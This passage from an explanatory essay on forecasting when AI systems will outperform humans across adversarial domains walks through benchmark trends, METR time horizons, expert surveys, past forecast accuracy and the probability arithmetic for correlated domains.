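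The estimated date also depends on when we start counting. Fifteen months from October 2025 is January 2027, but 15 months from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 is May 2026. The institute's date falls between the two because its trend line also takes other models into account. On that line, a leading model would have scored about 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was somewhat ahead of the trend. Forecasting only from the best model so far would have meant assuming that later models would keep that lead.

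The institute expected parity by June 2026 on dataset questions and by March 2026 on market questions, but not until November on both together. One likely reason is that different models led on each type, o3 on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, and overall parity requires one model that is good at both. Contests that combine several skills probably have the same problem. In an election, one AI system might write the best speeches and another might choose the best places to campaign well before any single system can do both.

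### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that AI's error falls by the same amount every year, but the decline may slow as the error approaches the irreducible error. GPT-4 scored 0.131 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 about 23 months later. The table extrapolates from those two results in three ways.

| Assumption | Time from 0.101 to 0.081 |
|---|---|
| The error falls by the same amount each year | 15 months |
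| The error falls by the same percentage each year | 20 months |
| The irreducible error is 0.07, and the rest falls by the same percentage each year | 35 months |

If the irreducible error were 0.081, AI could never do better than the superforecasters. We can't tell from two results which assumption is right, and a few more wouldn't help much, because the curves differ most in their predictions for the future. Lewis (2026) makes a more general objection in *General capability*. To extend a trend, we need a scale on which every step is an equally large improvement, because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has such a scale.

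The human baseline can move too. If superforecasters improved by 0.004 a year, perhaps by using AI, the gap would close at 0.012 a year and parity would take 20 months. If they improved as fast as AI did, parity would never come. The institute warned of this. It couldn't happen on ForecastBench while the human forecasts all dated from July 2024, but people in a live contest can improve over time.

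Progress may also have sped up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic found that the company's own index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Their report was published on 5 November 2026. If progress on ForecastBench sped up by the same factor, a wait of 15 months would shrink to 8, with a range of 5 to 10 months across the interval.

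METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it called this figure very uncertain. It also thought progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

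Even if the acceleration is real, it may not apply to most adversarial domains. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three other measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up where correct answers are harder to verify. A forecaster could reasonably use the faster rate for hacking, where success is easy to check, but has little reason yet to use it for diplomacy.

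### Extending time horizons

Many contests have no trend in scores to extend. For example, nobody publishes a monthly score for how well AI runs election campaigns. Forecasters often use time horizons instead.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task duration, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. It then has the AI try each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

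chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one-half), and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes b about 0.8. The curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a 10-minute task and about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

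These are averages over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it can do.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. It revised its tasks in January 2026 and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). It warned that the trend was sensitive to the choice of tasks. People had attempted only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks in a set, they can show that its horizon is long but can't measure its length.

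*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of roughly one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. The new tasks probably provide better evidence than using the old ones to estimate horizons beyond 16 hours, but their human completion times are mostly estimates.

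A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a working week of 40 hours, so the horizon must double about 5.6 times to grow from one to the other. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, that will take 20 months, and AI would reach year-long tasks in mid-2028. At the original doubling time of seven months, it would take until early 2030.

Turning this trend into a date for a single contest is much harder. A forecaster has to decide how long a task "win a price war" is, and assume it is as hard for AI as a software task of the same length. METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity work with clear instructions, and nobody tries to stop the AI from completing them. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in a contest were a thousandth of its software horizon, it would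 be ten doublings behind. Catching up would take three years at the current pace, and longer if progress in that contest were slower.

Even similar task sets can give very different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses another set of machine-learning tasks, puts GPT-5's horizon at 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's figure. The two sets' doubling times are closer than their horizons. At the WeirdML doubling time of 4.8 months, the choice of task set alone moves an estimated date by about 13 months.

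How fast AI time horizons grow may depend on how long they already are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks which take them 30 minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks are steadily harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's scale treats both as a tenfold gain. A doubling time estimated partly from progress below 30 minutes may be too short for longer horizons.

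AI agents also do much worse on companies' own work than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. That is fast progress, but the 50% horizon on these tasks is still a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

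The difference is larger at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Others had inferred horizons 33 and 41 times as long from benchmark trends. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only 18 months. But Naam finds that they are growing more slowly, so the delay is increasing. Some of the apparent slowness could be because researchers give AI harder tasks of the same length as it improves.

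Most adversarial domains also require judgement that computers cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its staff could use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 was still "borderline above the bar" on this task, Faisal reports, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier. A forecast about politics or war would most need a doubling time for judgement, but there are too few such tasks to calculate one.

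### Reasoning from crossing times

Another approach is to find the date when AI reached a certain level in one contest, then add the time AI took to get from that level to the top in another contest. This doesn't require a continuous record of scores, but it assumes that the two contests are alike.

In April 2026 a team of AI agents came seventh of eleven in the American student network-defence competition described earlier. If AI takes about two years to get from there to the top, as it did in programming contests, it will defend networks better than anyone by 2028. If it takes about eight years, as it did in Go from competent play, the date is 2034. If it takes 22 years, as chess programs did after the small computer of 1984, the date is 2048.

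The choice of comparison therefore matters more than anything else in this method. Programming is the closest match in subject and in the kind of AI involved, which is a reason to prefer the early date. But programming contestants are only ranked against each other, while a network defender faces opponents who adapt, so 2028 looks more like an early possibility than a central estimate.

The list of comparisons is also biased because it includes only contests where AI has finished crossing. StarCraft II still has no crossing time, almost eight years after AlphaStar first beat a professional, and leaving it out makes the typical crossing look quicker than it is. DeepMind moved on to other work, so the delay doesn't prove that StarCraft is especially hard. Crossing times depend on effort as well as difficulty, so a company's decision to spend heavily on one domain could make old comparisons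 useless.

### Asking experts and markets

Experts can account for things a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method or a limit that AI is about to reach. This improves a forecast only if they know something relevant and all interpret the question the same way.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Many respondents who gave early dates did not think the milestone would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes some of their reasons. Some pointed out that the benchmark tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one would eventually beat the baseline by luck. Others thought the final improvement would be extremely hard. The dates alone would not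 have shown that people were forecasting a quirk of the benchmark as much as the progress of AI.

Experts' opinions are also far from independent. Within days of METR's report on Anthropic, several prominent AI forecasters brought their dates forward, and Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as saying that rapid self-improvement by AI would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks such dates should mostly have moved months earlier, because the companies had already been describing similar progress. Twenty experts who revise their dates after reading the same report provide much less information than twenty who reached their views separately, because an error in the report would shift all their dates in the same direction.

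Prediction markets let people profit from correcting a popular mistake, but they are less useful for distant dates. At 4% interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in four years is worth about 85 cents today, unless the exchange pays interest on the money. A price of 85 cents could therefore mean an 85% chance or complete confidence. Few people trade on obscure contests, so a single enthusiast can move the price.

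### How past estimates turned out

Forecasts about single contests have been both too early and too late. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, guessed that a program might take ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap.

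In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach milestones in several games. The median answers were a little under four years for winning the World Series of Poker and six years for beating the best StarCraft II players while seeing only the screen. AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, so the question about Go was about a harder task, beating the best players after practising on only as many games as those players had played. The median answer was between 17 and 18 years.

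In 2025 the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

| Contest | Forecast | Outcome | How the forecast did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, world champion | Simon and Newell, 1958: by 1968 | 1997 | 29 years too early |
| Go, top professional | Coulom, 2014: about 2024 | 2016 | 8 years too late |
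| Poker, World Series | Researchers, 2016: about 2020 | 2019, but at a table of six, outside the tournament | About right |
| StarCraft II, best players | Researchers, 2016: 2022 | Not shown by late 2026 | At least 4 years too early |
| Go, with as little practice as a person | Researchers, 2016: about 2034 | Not shown by late 2026 | Too soon to tell |
| ForecastBench, parity with superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute, October 2025: November 2026 | Likely by July 2026 | 4 months too late |
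| Matching the best forecasters | Silver, 2025: 10 to 15 years | Likely by July 2026, on ForecastBench | Over 9 years too late |
| Matching the best forecasters | Cowen, 2025: 1 to 2 years | Likely by July 2026, on ForecastBench | Slightly too late |

The last three rows depend on accepting the benchmark's comparison with human forecasts from 2024, which Good Judgment disputes. Silver could also say he meant something more demanding than a set of yes-or-no questions.

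The Forecasting Research Institute's projections for the separate question types were also fairly accurate. It projected parity on dataset questions for June 2026 and later reported that AI had reached it in May. It projected parity on market questions for March, and an AI system first ranked above the superforecasters in July. But the original trend came from models with basic instructions and no access to news, unlike Cassi's system. Better software may therefore have made up for slower progress in the models themselves, which would partly explain the forecast's accuracy, or it may have brought parity earlier than forecast.

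A similar calculation for Metaculus shows how much such software matters. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten put the best AI forecasters at about 31 points and the professionals at 36. AI was gaining 0.9 points a month, so parity was about six months away. The 31 points included about eight added for specialised software, the equivalent of nine months' progress. If that software was worth twelve months instead, parity was less than three months away. By one measure, the bot team had already drawn level with the professionals in the spring.

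Forecasts of AI's general abilities have also missed in both directions. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the length of task the model can do without writing out its reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had estimated that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR found a factor of about two at Anthropic.

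*AI 2027*, by contrast, was too optimistic about its first few months. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted in August 2025 that its trend required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, by the end of that month, while the best model had about 75%. The trend also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and one commenter thought no model could close the gap in time. None did, but by Naam's account Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. The forecast was therefore a few months early on METR's tasks, although Naam thinks it overestimates the tasks AI can do in real work by a factor of more than 100.

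These cases are not a fair sample, because people remember bold forecasts and spectacular failures. Still, the closest estimates mostly concerned something researchers were already measuring, and looked only a year or so ahead. The long-range guesses missed by much more. Chess took about four times as long as Simon and Newell expected, and Go took less than a fifth as long as Coulom expected. Extending a trend seems to work reasonably well over short periods, because there is less time for the trend to change.

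### What one surprise can show

A bot won the summer Metaculus Cup in September 2026, an outcome that Metaculus users had given a 15% chance in July. Their forecast received a Brier score of 1.445, which is very poor on a scale where a 50% forecast gets 0.5. But events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 15% chance should still happen about three times in twenty, so one such event doesn't show that the users were badly calibrated.

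The result should still lower our confidence in the users a little. Suppose we thought the true chance was equally likely to be 15%, as the users estimated, or 40%. The bot's win was 2.7 times as likely under the second view, so we should now give that view a probability of about 73%. If we had started 90% confident in the users' estimate, we would still be 77% confident in it.

Stronger evidence would require many forecasts. If twenty independent events each had a 15% chance, seven or more would happen only about 2% of the time, so seven surprises would be good evidence of a bias. But forecasts about AI are rarely independent. One unusually good new model could win a forecasting cup, a programming final and a hacking contest in the same summer, and someone who had underestimated that model would be wrong about all three for the same reason.

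A group's measured accuracy also depends on which of its forecasts we score. The same Metaculus users gave a 95% chance that a bot would win a Cup before 2030. The September win settled that question too, and their Brier score on it was 0.005.

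## From single contests to all of them: how confident a few-year estimate can be

The date when AI outperforms people across a list of adversarial domains is the latest of the dates for the individual domains. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that AI will lead in each domain by a given year and still doubt that it will lead in all of them by then.

### Five domains at once

Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching superiority in each of five domains by the end of 2029. If success in one domain doesn't change the odds in the others, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If AI will succeed either in all five or in none, the chance is 60%.

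The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. In the fast world AI has a 90% chance in each domain, and in the slow world it has 30%. Each domain still has a 60% chance overall, but now

chance of all five = 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.30

The answer also depends on how many of the five AI has to win.

| Domains AI must win by 2029 | Independent | Fast or slow world | Always together |
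|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99% | 92% | 60% |
| At least three | 68% | 58% | 60% |
| At least four | 34% | 47% | 60% |
| All five | 8% | 30% | 60% |

When results across domains are correlated, AI tends to win all of them or none. This raises the chance that it wins every domain, lowers the chance that it wins at least one, and hardly changes the chance that it wins most. Two forecasters who disagree about how strongly the domains are correlated can therefore still agree on the chance that AI wins most of them, but not on the chance that it wins all of them.

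AI's chance of leading in every domain also can't exceed its chance in the hardest one. If AI has a 95% chance of leading in each of four domains and a 10% chance in war, its chance of leading in all five is at most 10%. Its chance of leading in at least three is still about 99% if the domains are independent.

The same thing happens to dates. Suppose the median wait in each of five domains is three years, with a 10% chance that it is under one year and a 10% chance that it is over nine. If the waits are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median wait until AI systems outperform humans in at least three domains is still three years, but the median wait for all five is about eight.

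It is uncertain how closely AI progress in one real domain tracks progress in others. The link may be close because the same general models now compete in many domains, so a model that gets better at planning should also get better at hacking, bargaining and trading. But some domains give much better feedback than others. In the Redwood Research article on software tasks, Greenblatt expected AI's 50% time horizon on easily checked projects to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, far longer than on most other work. According to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, thinks superintelligence could be only 12 to 18 months away, but he also calls AI's abilities "spiky".

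These links determine how much one result should change a forecast. In the illustration, a win in one domain raises the chance that we are in the fast world from 50% to 75%, which raises the chance of a win in each other domain from 60% to 75%. But if AI was likely to win at hacking in either world, because hacking is so easy to check, then a win there should change the forecast for politics only a little.

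### How much the definition matters

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, warns in an essay for Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition of powerful AI "can easily double or triple" the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. She shows this with three milestones for a field of work, based on what would happen if everyone in the field stopped working.

At "adequacy", machines could keep the field going without people, even if badly. No major industry has reached this point. Tractors have made farming far more productive, but they would produce nothing without farmers. At Cotra's "parity", which differs from parity in a test, losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people. At "supremacy", the field would do better without people, as in chess, where a human partner now adds nothing.

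Cotra expected AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year, so her dates for this one field range from about two years away to about five. She expected AI to master the production of its own chips, power and robots later still. She expected AI to be better than people at practically any physical contest with a measurable result only once people had nothing useful to add to that production. She thought every country would by then depend on a fully automated army.

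Survey results vary even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two milestones sound similar because jobs are made up of tasks. Even with one definition, different wording can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

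A forecaster has at least as many choices in defining "outperform" for adversarial domains. The opponent might be a typical professional or the best team with AI tools, and may have had time to study the system. In persuasion, AI has already beaten champion debaters in typed conversations with strangers, but nobody has tested whether it can beat a trusted friend in person over several months, which a stricter definition might require.

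### What the general forecasts measure

No major forecast gives a date for AI superiority across adversarial domains, so people usually use a forecast for AI in general. The AI Futures Project published its latest, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in November. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May. Metaculus lets users update their forecasts at any time, and its figures below were current in July. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February, with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

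| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
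| Metaculus, weaker definition | One system passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger definition | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | All four plausible; no probabilities |

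The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AI reaches the milestone this century, so their overall estimate is later. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, and even odds only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

Part of the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's comes from different definitions. The panel's AI has to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years, just as one domain can in the five-domain example. The project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, whereas the panel had to allow for everything that might happen.

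The two groups also disagree about the pace of progress, and recent evidence suggests that the panel underestimates it. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions an earlier study in which domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. This evidence is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because test scores can rise quickly without AI being able to do whole jobs.

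The AI Futures Project has changed its dates repeatedly. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, it moved them later at the end of 2025, when its new forecasting model predicted superintelligence in 2034. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) then moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he and his colleagues thought AI would probably replace even the company's researchers in 2027. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a range only a year or two wide is too narrow if the central date can move by two years within months.

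Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also differ from each other for reasons they can't fully explain. In a discussion on the project's blog, Eli Lifland wrote that, after allowing for their different inputs to the model, the biggest remaining reason his dates for automated coding differed from Kokotajlo's was probably "vibes".

None of these forecasts is a close substitute for one about adversarial domains. AI that was better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would probably lead in most contests soon afterwards, so that milestone is a rough guide to when AI will lead in most of them. But "virtually all" could leave out exactly the skills that decide wars and elections. The milestone also doesn't require AI to withstand an opponent who studies it. Amateurs learned to beat KataGo at Go even though it was better than every professional. AI might also lead in hacking, trading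 and persuasion before it reaches the milestone, while it is still bad at much ordinary office work.

The automated AI researcher would contribute to later progress, so a forecast of its arrival is also an estimate of when other abilities might start to improve faster. Metaculus's stronger definition includes human opponents who spend two hours trying to tell the machine from a person, but a machine could pass for human without outperforming humans.

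### AI that speeds up AI research

The November forecast depends mostly on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mainly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level, which would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress is a much bigger change than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Suppose researchers spend half of a project thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments to run. If the waiting takes as long as before, they would have to think and code 5.7 times as fast to finish the whole project 1.7 times as fast.

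METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Six years of progress at the old pace would take 4.6 years at the bottom of that range and two at the top. AI-driven research therefore moves the central date earlier but leaves a wide range around it. The effect should also be smaller in politics and war, where slow feedback would still limit AI.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the automated researcher will arrive, with central estimates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures or both. If those are wrong, several of the estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

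The project had met a similar problem in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated when coding would be automated, working separately from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. The three estimates were similar, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, though he and his coauthors had chosen the inputs themselves and admitted that they might have been biased. Less than three months later, METR published its estimate. Even the most aggressive version of the project's forecasting model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

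A surprise like that should greatly reduce our trust in a model. Suppose we were 90% confident in the August version, and a better model would have given the speed-up a 40% chance. If METR is right about the speed-up, our confidence in the August version should fall to about 47%.

Google's leaders also say AI is speeding up their research. The piece *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI). This suggests that the effect isn't limited to Anthropic, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

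thezvi expects rapid progress too, but puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates, and that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

### Chips, power and pauses

Limits on hardware probably won't stop progress before 2030. Bengio and colleagues report that, on current trends, the largest training run in 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's, and that chip production could support 100,000 times as much. The projected run would need 4–16 gigawatts of power. American power companies can probably supply about 10, so electricity could become a limit if the run needs more. Bengio and colleagues are less sure that investors will keep paying for this growth.

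Uncertainty about software is larger. By one estimate, better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, but the true figure could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, the total reduction could therefore be anywhere from 16-fold to about 1,300-fold.

Chips and power therefore have little effect on the central date of a forecast for the next few years, but they make very late dates more likely. If AI hasn't reached a milestone by 2030, computing power and the number of researchers may grow more slowly afterwards, and each step could take longer. An author at the AI Futures Project says this is why evidence for a later date can also make him less certain of the date.

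The 2026 pauses have had only a small direct effect so far. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra that October. But by December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses seem to have delayed one company by weeks or months. Withholding a finished model delays its public use, but its developer can still use it for research.

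A long pause that every leading company had to observe would matter much more. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so estimating what will actually happen requires adjusting them for that possibility. If AI has a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by 2029 without a long pause, and there is a 20% chance of a pause that would prevent it from doing so, the overall chance is 40%.

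Early forecasts could also make a pause more likely. Lifland and colleagues published theirs partly to argue for one. If governments agreed to pause and AI missed the 2027 date as a result, that wouldn't show that the forecast had been unreasonable.

### How to state a defensible estimate

A forecaster can make an estimate that others can check by working through five steps.

1. Name the domains, the human baseline, the deadline and how many domains AI has to win. The choice of domains should fit the purpose. Turner, for example, worries about AI that doesn't follow human intentions, and picks out persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. An investor might care only about trading and business.

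2. Give a probability for each domain, using tests from that domain where they exist. Where there are none, as in high-stakes negotiation, the forecaster should say that the number is a judgement.

3. Decide how closely the domains are linked. A fast world and a slow world are enough for a first attempt.

4. Allow for the chance that the method itself is wrong. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought its forecasting model was too confident in giving automated coding a 70% chance by January 2030, and reduced this to 60%. He would have got the same result by trusting the model 75% and giving the other 25% to a cautious guess of 30%.

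5. Say in advance what would change the estimate. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long forecasts if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. A forecaster should also name evidence for later dates, such as a year without improvement in several domains.

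Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, followed similar steps to estimate when AI could do all of a leading company's coding. They first estimated when AI would roughly match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They then listed seven gaps remaining before their goal, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback, and estimated how many months each would take. They assumed that if one gap took longer than expected, the others probably would too. Because AI had to close the gaps one after another, this assumption widened the range of possible totals without changing the average. AI improves at different contests at the same time, so here the same assumption also brings forward the estimated date when it outperforms humans in the last one.

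Lifland calculated 2028 but chose 2030 to allow for what the calculation left out, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. A programming error, found later, had shifted the calculated date by about nine months. In August 2026 Lifland thought 2030 had been the better estimate, but by November the evidence favoured the earlier date again. His wide range has therefore been more useful than either date.

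The table below applies the steps to the question of whether AI systems will outperform the best human teams working without AI tools by the end of 2029. The probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Domain | Fast world | Slow world | Overall, if each world is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Trading | 80% | 30% | 55% |
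| Negotiation | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| War | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

These figures imply a 62% chance that AI will lead in at least three domains and a 12% chance that it will lead in all five. If we give this calculation 80% weight and rough guesses of 30% and 5% the remaining 20%, the chances fall to 55% and 10%. Allowing for a 15% chance of a long pause lowers them to 47% and 9%.

### Why both extremes need better evidence

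To be 90% sure that AI will lead in all five domains by a given date, a forecaster needs to be about 98% sure of each if the outcomes are independent, and at least 90% sure of each however closely they are linked. It is easier to be confident that AI will lead in most of the domains, but near-certainty still requires almost ruling out the slow world. With the invented figures above, someone who is 80% sure of the fast world gets only an 82% chance that AI will lead in three or more domains, before allowing for errors or pauses. Trend lines can't rule out the slow world, because the steepest ones come from tasks that are easy to check and have no opponent.

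Dismissing a date within a few years also takes more confidence than it seems to. Suppose AI already leads in two of the five domains. Anyone who gives it less than a 5% chance of leading in most of them has to be more than 95% sure that it will win none of the other three. If those three are independent, AI's average chance across them has to be under 2%.

Past failures don't justify that much confidence. Simon and Newell were decades too early about chess, and Hinton was wrong about radiologists' jobs, but recent errors have mostly been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as progress they expected in six months typically took 6 to 18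 months. The comparison covers one short period and AI progress in general, not contests specifically. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that none is reliable enough to establish that general AI will come soon or to rule it out.

Better evidence for near-certainty or for dismissal would have to come from the domains themselves. Near-certainty would be much easier to defend if AI repeatedly beat leading negotiators and military staffs who had spent months studying it. If AI stayed below the best people in several domains for years, despite far more computing power and serious attempts to improve it, dismissal would be much easier to defend.
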